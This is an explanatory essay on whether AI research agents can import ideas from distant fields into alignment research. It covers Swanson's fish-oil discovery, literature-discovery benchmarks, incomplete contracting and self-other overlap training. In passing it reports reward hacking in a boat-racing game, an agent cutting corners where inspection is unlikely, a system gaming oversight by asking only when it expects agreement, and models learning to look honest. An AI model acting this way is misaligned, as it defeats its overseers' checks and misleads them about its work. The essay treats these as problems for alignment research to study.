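# Can Broadly Trained AI Researchers Supply Ideas That Alignment Research Missed?

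## What models absorb in training, and what the hope requires

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It exists because a capable system will not necessarily behave well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained why in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model in training learns to predict what comes next, which teaches it a great deal about how the world is but does not determine what it should value.

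An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs experiments and revises its ideas with little human direction. Anthropic has built and tested nine, with and without assigned research directions. The language models inside these agents were also trained on text about control theory, economics, biology, security engineering and philosophy, so some people hope that AARs will contribute useful ideas missing from the alignment literature. Others say that the models have this knowledge but rarely connect distant fields unless someone asks them to.

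### How a model comes to have read so much

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. *Process vs. Product*, an essay for lay readers, describes the steps. Developers start with a network whose connection strengths are random. They feed it the opening of a sentence, such as "The capital of France is", and it produces an arbitrary word such as "toaster". The training procedure then adjusts the connection strengths to make "Paris" more likely and every other word less likely, and repeats the process with more text.

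The model learns geography and other subjects because predicting text requires them, though nothing in this procedure singles them out. Amodei gives two examples. Nobody can reliably continue the words "two plus two equals" without some arithmetic, and in a story where Mary leaves an item in a room and Chuck removes it unseen, the next sentence may depend on what Mary believes. Similarly, a model that predicts the later pages of a tax enforcement paper or a control engineering textbook well has presumably picked up at least part of the argument.

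No researcher reads on that scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its survey of public discoveries, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), that mathematicians posted an average of 368 combinatorics papers a month to their shared preprint server in 2025. That is about twelve a day in one branch of mathematics. An alignment researcher who tried to keep up with several whole disciplines would have no time left for alignment.

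### The hope, and five things it needs

Scholarship contains many distant literatures, which seldom cite each other and use different vocabularies. A problem that is unsolved in one field may have a usable answer in another, under a name that nobody in the first field would think to search for. People often find such answers by luck. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, recounts a well-known example in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026). The number theorist Hugh Montgomery was studying the spacing of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are tied to the distribution of the primes. The physicist Freeman Dyson saw Montgomery's formula and recognised it from the mathematics of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model is trained on both literatures, so it ought to notice the resemblance without relying on a chance meeting.

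Patel argues in the same conversation that a human genius makes only a few connections in a lifetime, while copies of a model can go through every problem within their reach. Sanderson suggests giving the copies different material so that they do not all start with the same approach. For alignment, the proposal is that AARs could check each unsolved problem against one discipline after another, which no human group has read widely enough to do. This is cross-field transfer, which means taking a mechanism or method from a source field and using it on a problem in a target field.

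For the hope to come true in any given case, five conditions have to hold together:

1. A useful idea exists in another field, and alignment writers have missed it.
2. The model has learned that idea.
3. The model retrieves it while working on an alignment problem.
4. The model maps it correctly onto the problem.
5. Someone can tell whether the result works.

Wide reading directly helps a model only to learn the idea, and even there it doesn't guarantee much. Amodei tentatively suggested that larger models do better because models learn common patterns first and rarer ones as they grow. If he is right, a model learns a mechanism found in every introductory textbook more reliably than one found in three forgotten papers, and an idea that a whole field overlooked may well be in papers like those. Some knowledge was never written down. When Anthropic worked with specialists on the steps of a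 biological attack, Amodei said, some of what an attacker would need was scattered across textbooks, and some was laboratory know-how that no textbook contained. Safety engineers probably have unwritten know-how too.

Retrieval is thinking of the relevant source idea, and mapping is working out how its parts correspond to the target problem. Sanderson's examples show that either step can be hard when the other is easy. Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which none divides another. Its 2026 solution used Markov chains, random processes that move one step at a time. Sanderson says that a specialist who hears this suggestion, with one or two details, knows how to develop it. The hard part was therefore retrieval. With Montgomery and Dyson, the recognition took only a moment, but Sanderson considers it still somewhat open whether the link will help anyone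 prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Sanderson also offers a reason why retrieval might fail in a system that holds the knowledge. A model writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. A question about one field fills the context with that field's vocabulary, and a valuable link to another field is, almost by definition, an unlikely continuation. Patel doubts that this is the right level of explanation and thinks the tasks a model trains on matter more than how it writes. He suggests that coding agents learned to stop and search a whole codebase because training rewarded that step, and that mathematical problems that need two fields could reward the search for distant connections. He said he was guessing about what happens inside the companies. If he is right, weak retrieval is a gap in training that developers can close. Sanderson said he would be surprised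 not to see many more such connections within three years.

The last requirement is a way to tell whether the result works, which may be the hardest thing to supply in alignment. Even in mathematics, where proofs are unusually easy to check, recognizing a good idea can take decades. Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought symmetry was the right way to study polynomial equations, and about fifty years passed before Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois built on his idea. The academy rejected Galois's papers. Galois died in 1832, Joseph Liouville published the work only in 1846, and Camille Jordan's treatise, which set out something like modern group theory, appeared in 1870. Patel calls this a hundred-year verification loop. An alignment idea borrowed from economics could also be slow to gain recognition if it offers a better way of seeing the problem but doesn't raise any score.

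AI agents already do well on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that they complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as reimplementing a program or searching for vulnerabilities. Some alignment tasks are also what researchers call outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score the result without expert judgement. The question of whether a training method will still work for a much more capable system is not outcome-gradable.

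Running many copies makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other four conditions holds half the time, independently. Then one attempt in sixteen yields a sound idea, and a thousand attempts yield about sixty, mixed in with more than nine hundred unsound ones that may look much the same. According to Sanderson, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich complains that even if ninety-nine in a hundred machine-written papers are right, a reader who must hunt for the hidden error cannot tell which papers are worth the time.

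### Patel's question and two replies

The Dwarkesh Podcast released the Amodei interview on 8 August 2023, when Anthropic's current model was Claude 2. Patel asked Amodei what he, as a scientist, made of the fact that AI systems had memorised more or less all human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and that this might lead to a cure.

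Amodei said that discovery and creativity tend to become vague when examined, and that models do show an everyday creativity, as when they write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy. He agreed that they had made no big scientific discoveries. He thought this was mainly because they weren't skilled enough. Someone had recently graded them a B or B minus, and he expected scaling to improve that. But he said he did not really have an answer for why models don't already have some advantage if they know more than people. His best suggestion was that a discovery takes both connecting pieces of knowledge and a fairly high level of skill. He expected the advantage of broad knowledge to appear early in biology, because discovery there depends on knowing a great many things, while physics requires thinking hard about a formula. He described the models as "just on the cusp" of putting their knowledge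 together.

In the terms used above, Amodei attributed most of the problem to the model's limited ability to use what it knows, and he treated this limit as temporary. He did not distinguish between failing to think of an idea and failing to work it out.

The economist Alex Tabarrok had a different reply, which he recalled in February 2025 in *Dwarkesh's Question*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. In 2023 he had quipped, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." This can be tested. If models can already make the connections and people just haven't asked for them, a fairly light prompt should bring them out. By 2025 Tabarrok thought this was "less clear", and he passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* points to a difficulty, which is that models come close to insight when the prompt contains the right hints, but users do not know which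 connection to ask for.

Others were unsure whether the premise was true. Abram Demski, writing on the Alignment Forum, asked readers for cases in which a model had produced an insight that helped a scientific or mathematical project and was available nowhere else. Cole Wyeth predicted that there were none, while Demski thought it plausible that there were some. The test is demanding, and it has to be applied carefully to cross-field transfer, because a borrowed idea is by definition available somewhere and it is the idea's use on the target problem that has to be new.

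The exchange is now old, and later results have to be weighed against it. METR notes that Patel was still making the complaint in April 2025, and its figures to August 2026 show how much has changed since. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. METR counts 18 of those 39 as corroborated AI discoveries. In mathematics, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026. But seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency show no clear change of pace. METR lists several possible reasons for the unevenness, including how much money people spend on each kind of search and how much the companies keep secret.

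These counts refute the broad claim that models discover nothing. They are weaker evidence that models make connections, since an agent can find a flaw in OpenSSL by reading one program closely. Mathematics provides better evidence. Patel told Sanderson in June 2026 that models could now do what he had asked Amodei about, at least in mathematics, and admitted that he was moving the goalposts by asking for more. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) also describes AI systems spotting connections between distant fields of mathematics. It is unclear, however, how much wide reading contributed to these gains. METR mentions one possible explanation, the move from training on human text to training directly against results in the world. If that move produced the gains, they may not carry over to problems where nobody can score the result.

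### How much did the model have to be told?

Tabarrok's quip raises the question of what counts as asking. In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to write code and can afford to have people inspect one change in fifty. The agent has started cutting corners on the changes that look least likely to be inspected. The company wants honest work without paying for more inspections, and it puts the problem to a model in one of four ways.

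| Level of prompting | What the model receives | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The problem alone | Deciding to look elsewhere, choosing a field, finding the idea, mapping it |
| 1 | The problem, and "look in other fields" | Choosing a field, finding the idea, mapping it |
| 2 | The problem, and "look in economics" | Finding the idea, mapping it |
| 3 | The problem, and the idea: tax offices audit at random and set fines so high that cheating does not pay on average | Mapping it |

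Even at level 3 there is real work to do. Let g be what a cheat gains when no audit comes, p the chance of an audit, and F the fine. Cheating loses money on average when pF is greater than (1 − p)g, so with one audit in fifty the fine must exceed forty-nine times the gain. A tax return corresponds to a code change and an audit to an inspection. The fine is the awkward part. A taxpayer can read the law and weigh the penalty in advance, while a model in training adjusts to penalties that it actually receives, which at this rate are rare, and once training stops it receives none. A careful mapping would keep the random selection, which takes away the agent's ability to guess where inspectors will look, and would rethink the punishment. (Alignment researchers know about random audits already, so the example would not count as a find.)

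Success means something different at each level. When the prompt supplies the idea, success is evidence only about mapping. When it names economics, a person has already made the choice that Patel wanted to see a model make. The full hope requires success at Level 0. Level 1 also matters, because "look in other fields" takes no insight to write and a developer could add it to every AAR's instructions. If models succeed with that line and fail without it, Tabarrok was close to right and the remedy is easy.

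A prompt's wording can still understate how much people contributed. METR quotes Anthropic's description of a prompt that "essentially amounts to" asking its Mythos Preview model to find a security vulnerability in a program. That prompt is clearly level 0, but METR warns that such generic prompts can hide the expertise people contributed by choosing the problem, training the model, and verifying its output.

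## Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome: a discovery made by joining two literatures

Raynaud's syndrome is a circulation disorder in which cold makes the small arteries in the fingers and toes tighten until little blood gets through, and the skin turns white and hurts. Doctors call the syndrome primary when it occurs alone and secondary when it comes with another disease, such as scleroderma. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that eating fish oil might help. He had trained as a physicist and had no patients or laboratory.

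Swanson compared two sets of biomedical articles. The 25 articles in one set supported the claim that dietary fish oil changes the blood in certain ways. The 34 in the other dealt with how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's syndrome. Neither set cited the other, so a reader following the references in one would not have reached the other. In a later letter to the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science*, Swanson called the idea that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's "a hypothesis not previously proposed".

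### The argument, link by link

Researchers now call this reasoning the A-B-C pattern. If A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. Here A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's syndrome, and B is anything that links the two. Swanson's argument had three main B terms.

| B term | Fish-oil articles (A affects B) | Raynaud's articles (B affects C) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity, or thickness | Fish oil lowers it | Patients often have thick blood, which moves slowly through narrow vessels |
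| Platelet aggregation, the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot | Fish oil reduces it | Patients' platelets often clump too readily, which obstructs the flow |
| Vessel constriction | Fish oil makes vessels less ready to tighten | Tightening of the small arteries is the attack itself |

The fish-oil findings came largely from research on diet and heart disease, which doctors treating Raynaud's syndrome had little reason to read. *Biological effects of fish oils in relation to chronic diseases* (1986), for example, links the low rate of cardiovascular disease among Greenland's Inuit to the seal, whale and fish they eat, and reports that the fats of these animals help prevent blood clotting.

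Fish oil lowers blood viscosity and high viscosity makes Raynaud's worse, so the chain predicts a benefit. A reader who got the direction of either link wrong would predict harm. Even with both directions right, the conclusion can be false. The oil might thin the blood too little for a patient to notice, or thick blood might accompany the disease without making it worse. Three B terms make a stronger case than one, because the conclusion can still hold if one link fails. They are not fully independent, though, since clumping platelets release substances that constrict blood vessels.

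The two fields were also closer than one would guess from the missing citations. In 1985, *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*, by Belch, Shaw and colleagues, reported a test of another dietary oil on 21 patients. The researchers wanted to raise the body's production of prostaglandin E1, an unstable substance that doctors had used against Raynaud's, by supplying the fatty acid from which the body makes it. So at least one group of Raynaud's researchers was already thinking about fatty acids, and might have thought of fish oil if they had read the heart-disease papers.

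### What the clinical trial found

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) ran the test at Albany Medical College and reported it in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients with primary or secondary Raynaud's to take fish oil or an olive oil placebo. The fish-oil group took 12 capsules a day, which together contained 3.96 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid, an omega-3 fatty acid found in fish. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers who assessed them knew who was taking which oil.

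Swanson quoted the researchers' conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". According to *Raynaud’s Disease (Holistic)*, a guide to supplements from the health system PeaceHealth, the spasms became less severe in 5 of 11 people taking fish oil, and the oil worked in primary but not secondary Raynaud's. PeaceHealth gives the treatment two stars out of three, its grade for contradictory, insufficient or preliminary evidence.

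Swanson's prediction therefore held for part of the disease, in one small trial. Perhaps it failed for secondary Raynaud's because the underlying illness narrows the vessels in a way that fish oil does not affect. Reading the 59 articles together would not have settled whether that is the reason.

Swanson also concluded more broadly that logically related literatures that have no contact with each other could yield new knowledge. The trial is weaker evidence for this. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah said they ran it because omega-3 fatty acids improve how vessels respond to a shortage of blood, and a specialist could have found that reason in the fish-oil research without Swanson's help.

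### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson published a second case in 1988, in which A was magnesium and C was migraine. He listed eleven indirect connections between them. One involved spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may set off an attack. Another involved platelets, as in the fish oil case.

Later measurements supported him, with some complications. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which detects chemical signals from living tissue, and found that magnesium in patients' brains was low during an attack. Blood measurements had given inconsistent results until a new electrode let researchers measure ionised magnesium, the charged form that is free to act, separately from the rest. Using this electrode, *ionized mg in migraine headache* (1992) found low levels in 42% of patients having a migraine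 attack, against 23% of those with severe continuous headache. Total magnesium in the blood was normal in both groups, so a routine test would not have shown the difference.

The results of treatment have been less clear-cut. The New York Headache Center's *Magnesium and migraines* (2015), written by a specialist who recommends magnesium to every migraine sufferer, recalls dramatic relief when deficient patients received it by infusion. Studies of oral magnesium found a smaller benefit, which the specialist attributes to poor absorption. A textbook chapter, *Magnesium in headache* (2011), calls magnesium's role in how migraine develops "well-described".

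Swanson's magnesium hypothesis has had the longer clinical follow-up, and it makes his fish oil hypothesis harder to dismiss as a lucky guess. But Swanson chose to publish these two cases, and they don't show how many plausible chains he or anyone else followed without success, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson called what he had found "undiscovered public knowledge." Its pieces are all published, but no one has drawn the conclusion that follows from them because no one has read them together. The search for such conclusions is called literature-based discovery. *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in research, describes it as connecting pieces of knowledge in existing publications to create new knowledge.

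A program can do parts of the work, such as filtering and counting terms. *Finding New Connections between Concepts from Medline Database Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (2026) describes Swanson's procedure. The searcher picks a problem and gathers the articles about it, then gathers the articles on a second topic that might help to solve it. The searcher then filters for important words and phrases that occur in both sets, which are the candidate B terms, and scores each one.

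Swanson had to choose Raynaud's himself. He also had to judge whether "viscosity" meant the same thing in both sets of articles, which way each effect ran, and whether the links together made a case worth a doctor's time. This judging is most of the work. If a disease had a hundred B terms, and each also appeared in research on a hundred substances, there would be ten thousand chains, and most of them would be trivial, already known or wrong.

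Language models can now help judge proposed connections, though unevenly. *FindLink* (2026) describes a system that assesses whether published findings support one. On a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, the system scored 92.36 out of 100 for respecting the limits of the original studies. Its lowest score, 78.40, was for deciding whether the evidence was sufficient, the judgement Swanson left to a clinical trial.

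### Hiding a connection and asking a model to find it

Researchers test whether models can do what Swanson did by hiding a published connection and asking a model to recover it. The test closest to cross-field transfer comes from Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*. They looked for citations through which a paper had borrowed an idea from an unrelated topic. One example is the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, which generate images and other data. Its method gradually converts complicated data into a simple distribution, and it cites a 1997 physics paper on driving a system from one equilibrium state to another. The data correspond to the initial state and the simple distribution to the final one.

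Most citations between topics don't involve borrowing an idea. A language model screened the citations and removed about 91%, mainly because the citing paper mentioned the other only as background. For each one that remained, a language model wrote a statement of the problem, about twenty words long on average, that left out the borrowed idea. Jung and colleagues had 1,300 problems in the end, 50 from each of 26 fields. They mixed the true source paper for each problem with 150 decoys that looked relevant but that a language model judged unhelpful.

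Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the model tested, ranked the true source in its top ten for 81% of the problems and first for 58%. Random ranking would put it in the top ten for 7% and first for 1%. The best of eleven ordinary search programs put it in the top ten for 26%. These programs look for papers that resemble the question, so they often miss useful papers from distant fields.

The model gets far more help than Swanson had. As at level 3 of the prompting scale, it is given the source idea, though here it must pick that idea out from a pool of others. It never has to think of nonequilibrium physics on its own. Jung and colleagues point out that their figure depends on the pool already containing the answer, and that searching the whole literature would probably be harder.

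Two side experiments bear more directly on retrieval. In one, the language model GLM-5.3 read only the problem and wrote an imaginary passage that might answer it. A keyword search then ranked the candidates by similarity to that passage. The search placed the true source in its top ten for 44% of problems, up from 16% when it used the problem statement alone. So the model could often describe something like the missing idea without having seen it.

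In the other experiment, Jung and colleagues trained search programs on 10,573 more examples of borrowed ideas. A small program's score rose from 12% to 50%, while the same amount of training on ordinary search and citation data left it at 13% or below. Programs also improved in broad areas of science that the researchers had kept out of their training. This fits Patel's guess that training can fix weak retrieval, although these programs only rank papers they are given.

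### When the model has already read the answer

Training data that contained the answers could also explain the 81% and the 44%. Jung and colleagues drew their problems from papers published between 2010 and 2025, and both language models date from 2026. If a model was trained on the diffusion paper, its training data included the paper's own description of the physics it borrowed.

A test of discovery can be worthless if the model's training data already contains the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. If the model answers correctly, nobody can tell whether it made the connection or reproduced it from its training data. Swanson's own cases are useless as tests because any widely trained model has probably been trained on the claim that fish oil may help Raynaud's, if only from a page about supplements.

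The usual defence is to split papers by date and test a model only on connections published after its training data end. The training data may include papers linking A to B and B to C, but they cannot include the paper that linked A to C. In pilot experiments for *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark built from computer science papers, splits that ignored dates gave substantially higher scores, as one would expect if the models had been trained on the texts. For its final test, *RATIO* used only papers that appeared after the release of every model it evaluated.

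Most date splits are less strict, and they stop working once newer models train on later papers. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used only papers from 2024 onward, which had little overlap with the training data of models like GPT-4o. The same cutoff would not prevent overlap with the training data of a 2026 model.

It is also hard to determine when a model's training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model's release date gives only the latest possible cutoff, and that many models have several cutoffs from different phases of training. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that its developers asked five models directly about ten recent papers each, and that no model recognised any of them. The developers say they still cannot prove that the models were unaware of every paper in their test.

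In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how scores differ before and after such a date. They gave seven frontier models the titles and abstracts of the works that a paper cites, limited to those published before it, and asked for five distinct guesses at what the paper proposed. The test covered 643 papers in machine learning, astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. Other models judged whether each guess matched the paper's proposal. Between 3.4% and 15.0% of guesses matched, depending on the model and the field.

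The figure is low partly because each paper has one central idea, so five distinct guesses can't all match it. The best single model in each field made at least one matching guess for about 55% of papers. For the date split, Chen and colleagues separated out the 236 papers that first appeared after 22 March 2026. On those papers, 12.4% of the best single model's guesses still matched. Across all seven models, the match rate was 2.7 percentage points higher on the earlier papers, but the two groups differ in subject, so memory may not be the cause.

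The 22 March cutoff is an estimate, which Chen and colleagues reached by subtracting 116 days from the release date of one model, Kimi K3. They have not yet checked the judges against human readers, and most of the team works for the company developing the system. The task also isn't specifically about distant fields. But memory of the finished papers is unlikely to explain most of the matches on the later papers, so models can apparently infer many unpublished ideas from a reading list that someone else chose.

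### What happens as the help changes

More help doesn't guarantee a good answer. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran a test at level 3, giving models summaries of the two earlier papers that a later paper had combined and asking for the insight that joined them. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a very small open model, which averaged 4.75 out of 10. A score in that range means the answer identified the right topic but missed the actual contribution. The test papers date from after July 2023, so Gemini 3 Pro had probably been trained on some of them. Its low score is more convincing for that reason, since such contamination would raise it. Training helped here too, and the small model beat Gemini 3 Pro by 34% after training on such pairs.

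*OpenFrontiers* (2026) is near the other end of the scale, close to level 0. Its main test gives models 40 research problems that people have since solved, with no reading list or search engine, although the solutions need not come from another field. Models solved between zero and three of the problems. Several typically stopped in under five minutes, though they were allowed three hours. When told to continue, GPT-6.1-sol went from two solved problems to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from none to four. The instruction to continue contained no information about the answers, so these gains give some support to Tabarrok's quip that nobody had asked, though even the most successful model left 33 of the 40 problems unsolved.

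In all of these tests someone else had picked the problem and knew the answer, whereas Swanson started with neither. In 1986 the evidence for the fish-oil connection was spread over 59 articles that any medical library could supply, but finding it required someone who wanted to know what might help one particular disease. Doctors then had to check the idea by giving patients the oil, exposing them to cold and seeing whether the oil delayed the spasm.

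## What alignment research took from economics, neuroscience and safety engineering

A model can bring in an idea that alignment research has missed only if such an idea exists. People use "missed" in three senses when they argue about whether such ideas exist.

Sometimes nobody who works on alignment has read about an idea from another field. Doctors who treated Raynaud's syndrome seem not to have read about fish oil, and a well-read outsider could help them just by mentioning it. Sometimes researchers have read about an idea and rejected it. Mentioning it again wastes their time unless something has changed since, such as the kind of model they work with. Other ideas have had readers and supporters for years, but nobody has made them work. Those need engineering and experiments more than another mention.

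An automated alignment researcher would find it hard to tell whether alignment researchers never considered an idea or tried it and gave up, because people rarely publish their reasons for dropping an idea. For example, a model trained on everything in print about auctions still can't know whether alignment researchers ever tried using them.

### How isolated is the field?

One way to look for a gap is to measure how much alignment researchers work with people in other fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts how often AI safety researchers write papers with people in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies bias, fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the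 papers that matched. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 44.6% contained only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.

They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also measured how often a chain of five co-authorships could connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. It connected 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. So the separation is real, but modest on this second measure.

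Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes from one side to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific co-authors, whatever they write about. And 51% of the authors in the network had published work matching terms from both lists.

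These numbers are only indirect evidence about whether other fields can supply ideas to alignment research. AI ethics is about the closest field to AI safety. Safety researchers who seldom work with ethicists probably work even less with control engineers or biologists, but Roytburg and Miller did not measure that. Their data also leave out everything before 2020, as well as journals, preprints and company reports, where a good deal of alignment work appears.

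A more basic limit of co-authorship data is that it records who worked together, not who read whom. An alignment researcher could spend a year studying contract theory without meeting an economist. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation.

Citations would capture more of what researchers read, but many are courtesies, like the background mentions that Jung and colleagues had to screen out in their search for borrowed ideas. Citations also rarely record rejected ideas, since hardly anyone cites a theory to say they decided against it. The data can therefore look the same whether a field has never heard of a mechanism or has considered it and dropped it.

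The field's history gives a reason to doubt that it is closed to outside ideas. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were worried about threats to human survival. In 2016, Dario Amodei and five co-authors turned such worries into a list of engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The field took red-teaming from computer security, where specialists attack their own systems to find weaknesses before a clever adversary does. Red-teaming is now a standard way to test language models.

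Given these origins, alignment research has probably not overlooked the well-known ideas of philosophy or computer security. The history is weaker evidence that it has covered the ideas of disciplines that fewer of its researchers came from. Three cases in which people brought in ideas from such disciplines show in more detail what happens in a transfer.

### Economics: contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives that designers give AI systems with the contracts that people sign. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a computer scientist at Berkeley. Gillian Hadfield was a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California and had been publishing on incomplete contracts since 1990, so finding the relevant ideas in economics was no obstacle.

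In economics, a principal is a person who hires someone else, the agent, to act for them. An ideal contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, so that the agent always did best by doing what the principal wanted. Nobody can write a contract that complete. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties surely don't mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but their agreement includes neither exception.

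In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The designer writes a reward function R, which gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The designer's real preferences are another function, V(s, a), which nobody has written down. The system is misaligned wherever R and V favour different actions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets for points without finishing the race.

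Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. Later someone puts a vase in its path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can move ten boxes an hour by going straight through the vase, or nine by going round it, and that the owner values the vase as much as five boxes. The robot's reward, R, is then ten for going through and nine for going round. The value to the owner, V, is also nine for going round, but only five for going through because the broken vase cancels out five of the ten boxes. R and V were equal for every action while the room was empty, so testing there could not have revealed the difference.

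They match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for errors in rewards.

| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Side effects that the designer did not foresee |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More design and engineering costs too much |
| A court could not observe or verify the condition | No known technique lets the system learn the condition |
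| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward later |
| The parties expect a court to settle what they left out | The designer leaves some decisions to a third party |

They conclude from this that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. A designer should assume that the reward is wrong somewhere and plan for the error, as a lawyer does with a contract.

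Economists have worked on that planning problem for decades, and some of their results are not obvious. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong incentive for the measured task draws effort away from the other. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less of the creative problem-solving that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may serve it better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Speed is easier to reward than consideration for other drivers, so a designer may get a better car by rewarding speed less than the technology allows.

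That remedy may not fully carry over to AI systems. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches problem-solving because she cares about her pupils or her profession. A system trained from scratch has no such motive, so weakening one reward does not lead it to pursue whatever the designer left out. This is less clear for language models, since pretraining may give them cooperative habits that a weak reward would not disturb.

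Another borrowed result is Michael Spence's 1973 account of signalling, which showed how an employer who can't see ability directly might still identify able applicants by offering higher pay to those with more education. If education takes able people sufficiently less effort, only they will find it worth getting, even if it teaches them nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could similarly signal good alignment, because a badly aligned system loses more, by its own measure, when it is overruled than a well-aligned one does. They also note that a system could exploit this by asking often about decisions where it expects agreement and never about the rest.

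Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss where the comparison between contracts and AI rewards fails. Human agents have their own interests, so principals have to pay them, while an AI system in theory has only the goal its designer chose. They answer that a conflict of interest still appears once the system has trained on a flawed reward. Designers also don't bargain with a machine over its reward, so explanations that attribute gaps in contracts to bargaining have no clear counterpart in AI.

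The remaining difference is in the penalties that humans and robots face. A human mover paid by the box would walk round the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Law and custom add this unwritten term to her contract, but it has no effect on a robot, which has no wages, reputation or shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that predict which actions a community would condemn and count those actions as losses. They argue against a fixed list of norms because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless perhaps the patients consider it sacred.

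*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* contains no experiment, so it can't show that the borrowed theory improves any system. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) took up its analogy, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites the paper alongside works of moral philosophy and game theory. Incomplete contracts have been in the alignment literature for eight years, so a model that suggested them today would not be supplying an idea the field had missed.

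Some of the remaining work on the idea has become easier. A language model can often predict what people would condemn, which is a large part of what the proposal lacked in 2018. Getting the model to act on that prediction is a separate problem, as Amodei's distinction between knowledge and values implies. An AAR could help by turning the proposal into a training method and testing it.

### Neuroscience: representing oneself and others alike

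AE Studio started in brain-computer interfaces and consulting, and moved into alignment because it believed that many plausible solutions had been explored by few people. This is close to the hope behind AARs, except that at AE Studio people do the exploring. One of the company's projects, self-other overlap, comes from research on empathy.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, start from findings about empathy in the brain. According to some theories, we understand another person's state partly by using the brain activity that represents our own. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more of this overlap between self and other in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less of it when they see others in pain, and are more likely to deceive. These are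 correlations, so they don't show whether increasing the overlap would make anyone more honest.

The researchers tried to increase it in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model has the goal of stealing some item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both prompts, and at one chosen layer its internal activity forms two lists of n numbers, A_self and A_other. The training loss is the average squared difference between them:

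L = (1/n) × Σ (A_self,i − A_other,i)²

Training makes small changes to the model that reduce L. The formula has no term for honesty or for a correct answer. Supporters see this as an advantage because rewarding honest-looking answers may only teach a deceptive model to look honest.

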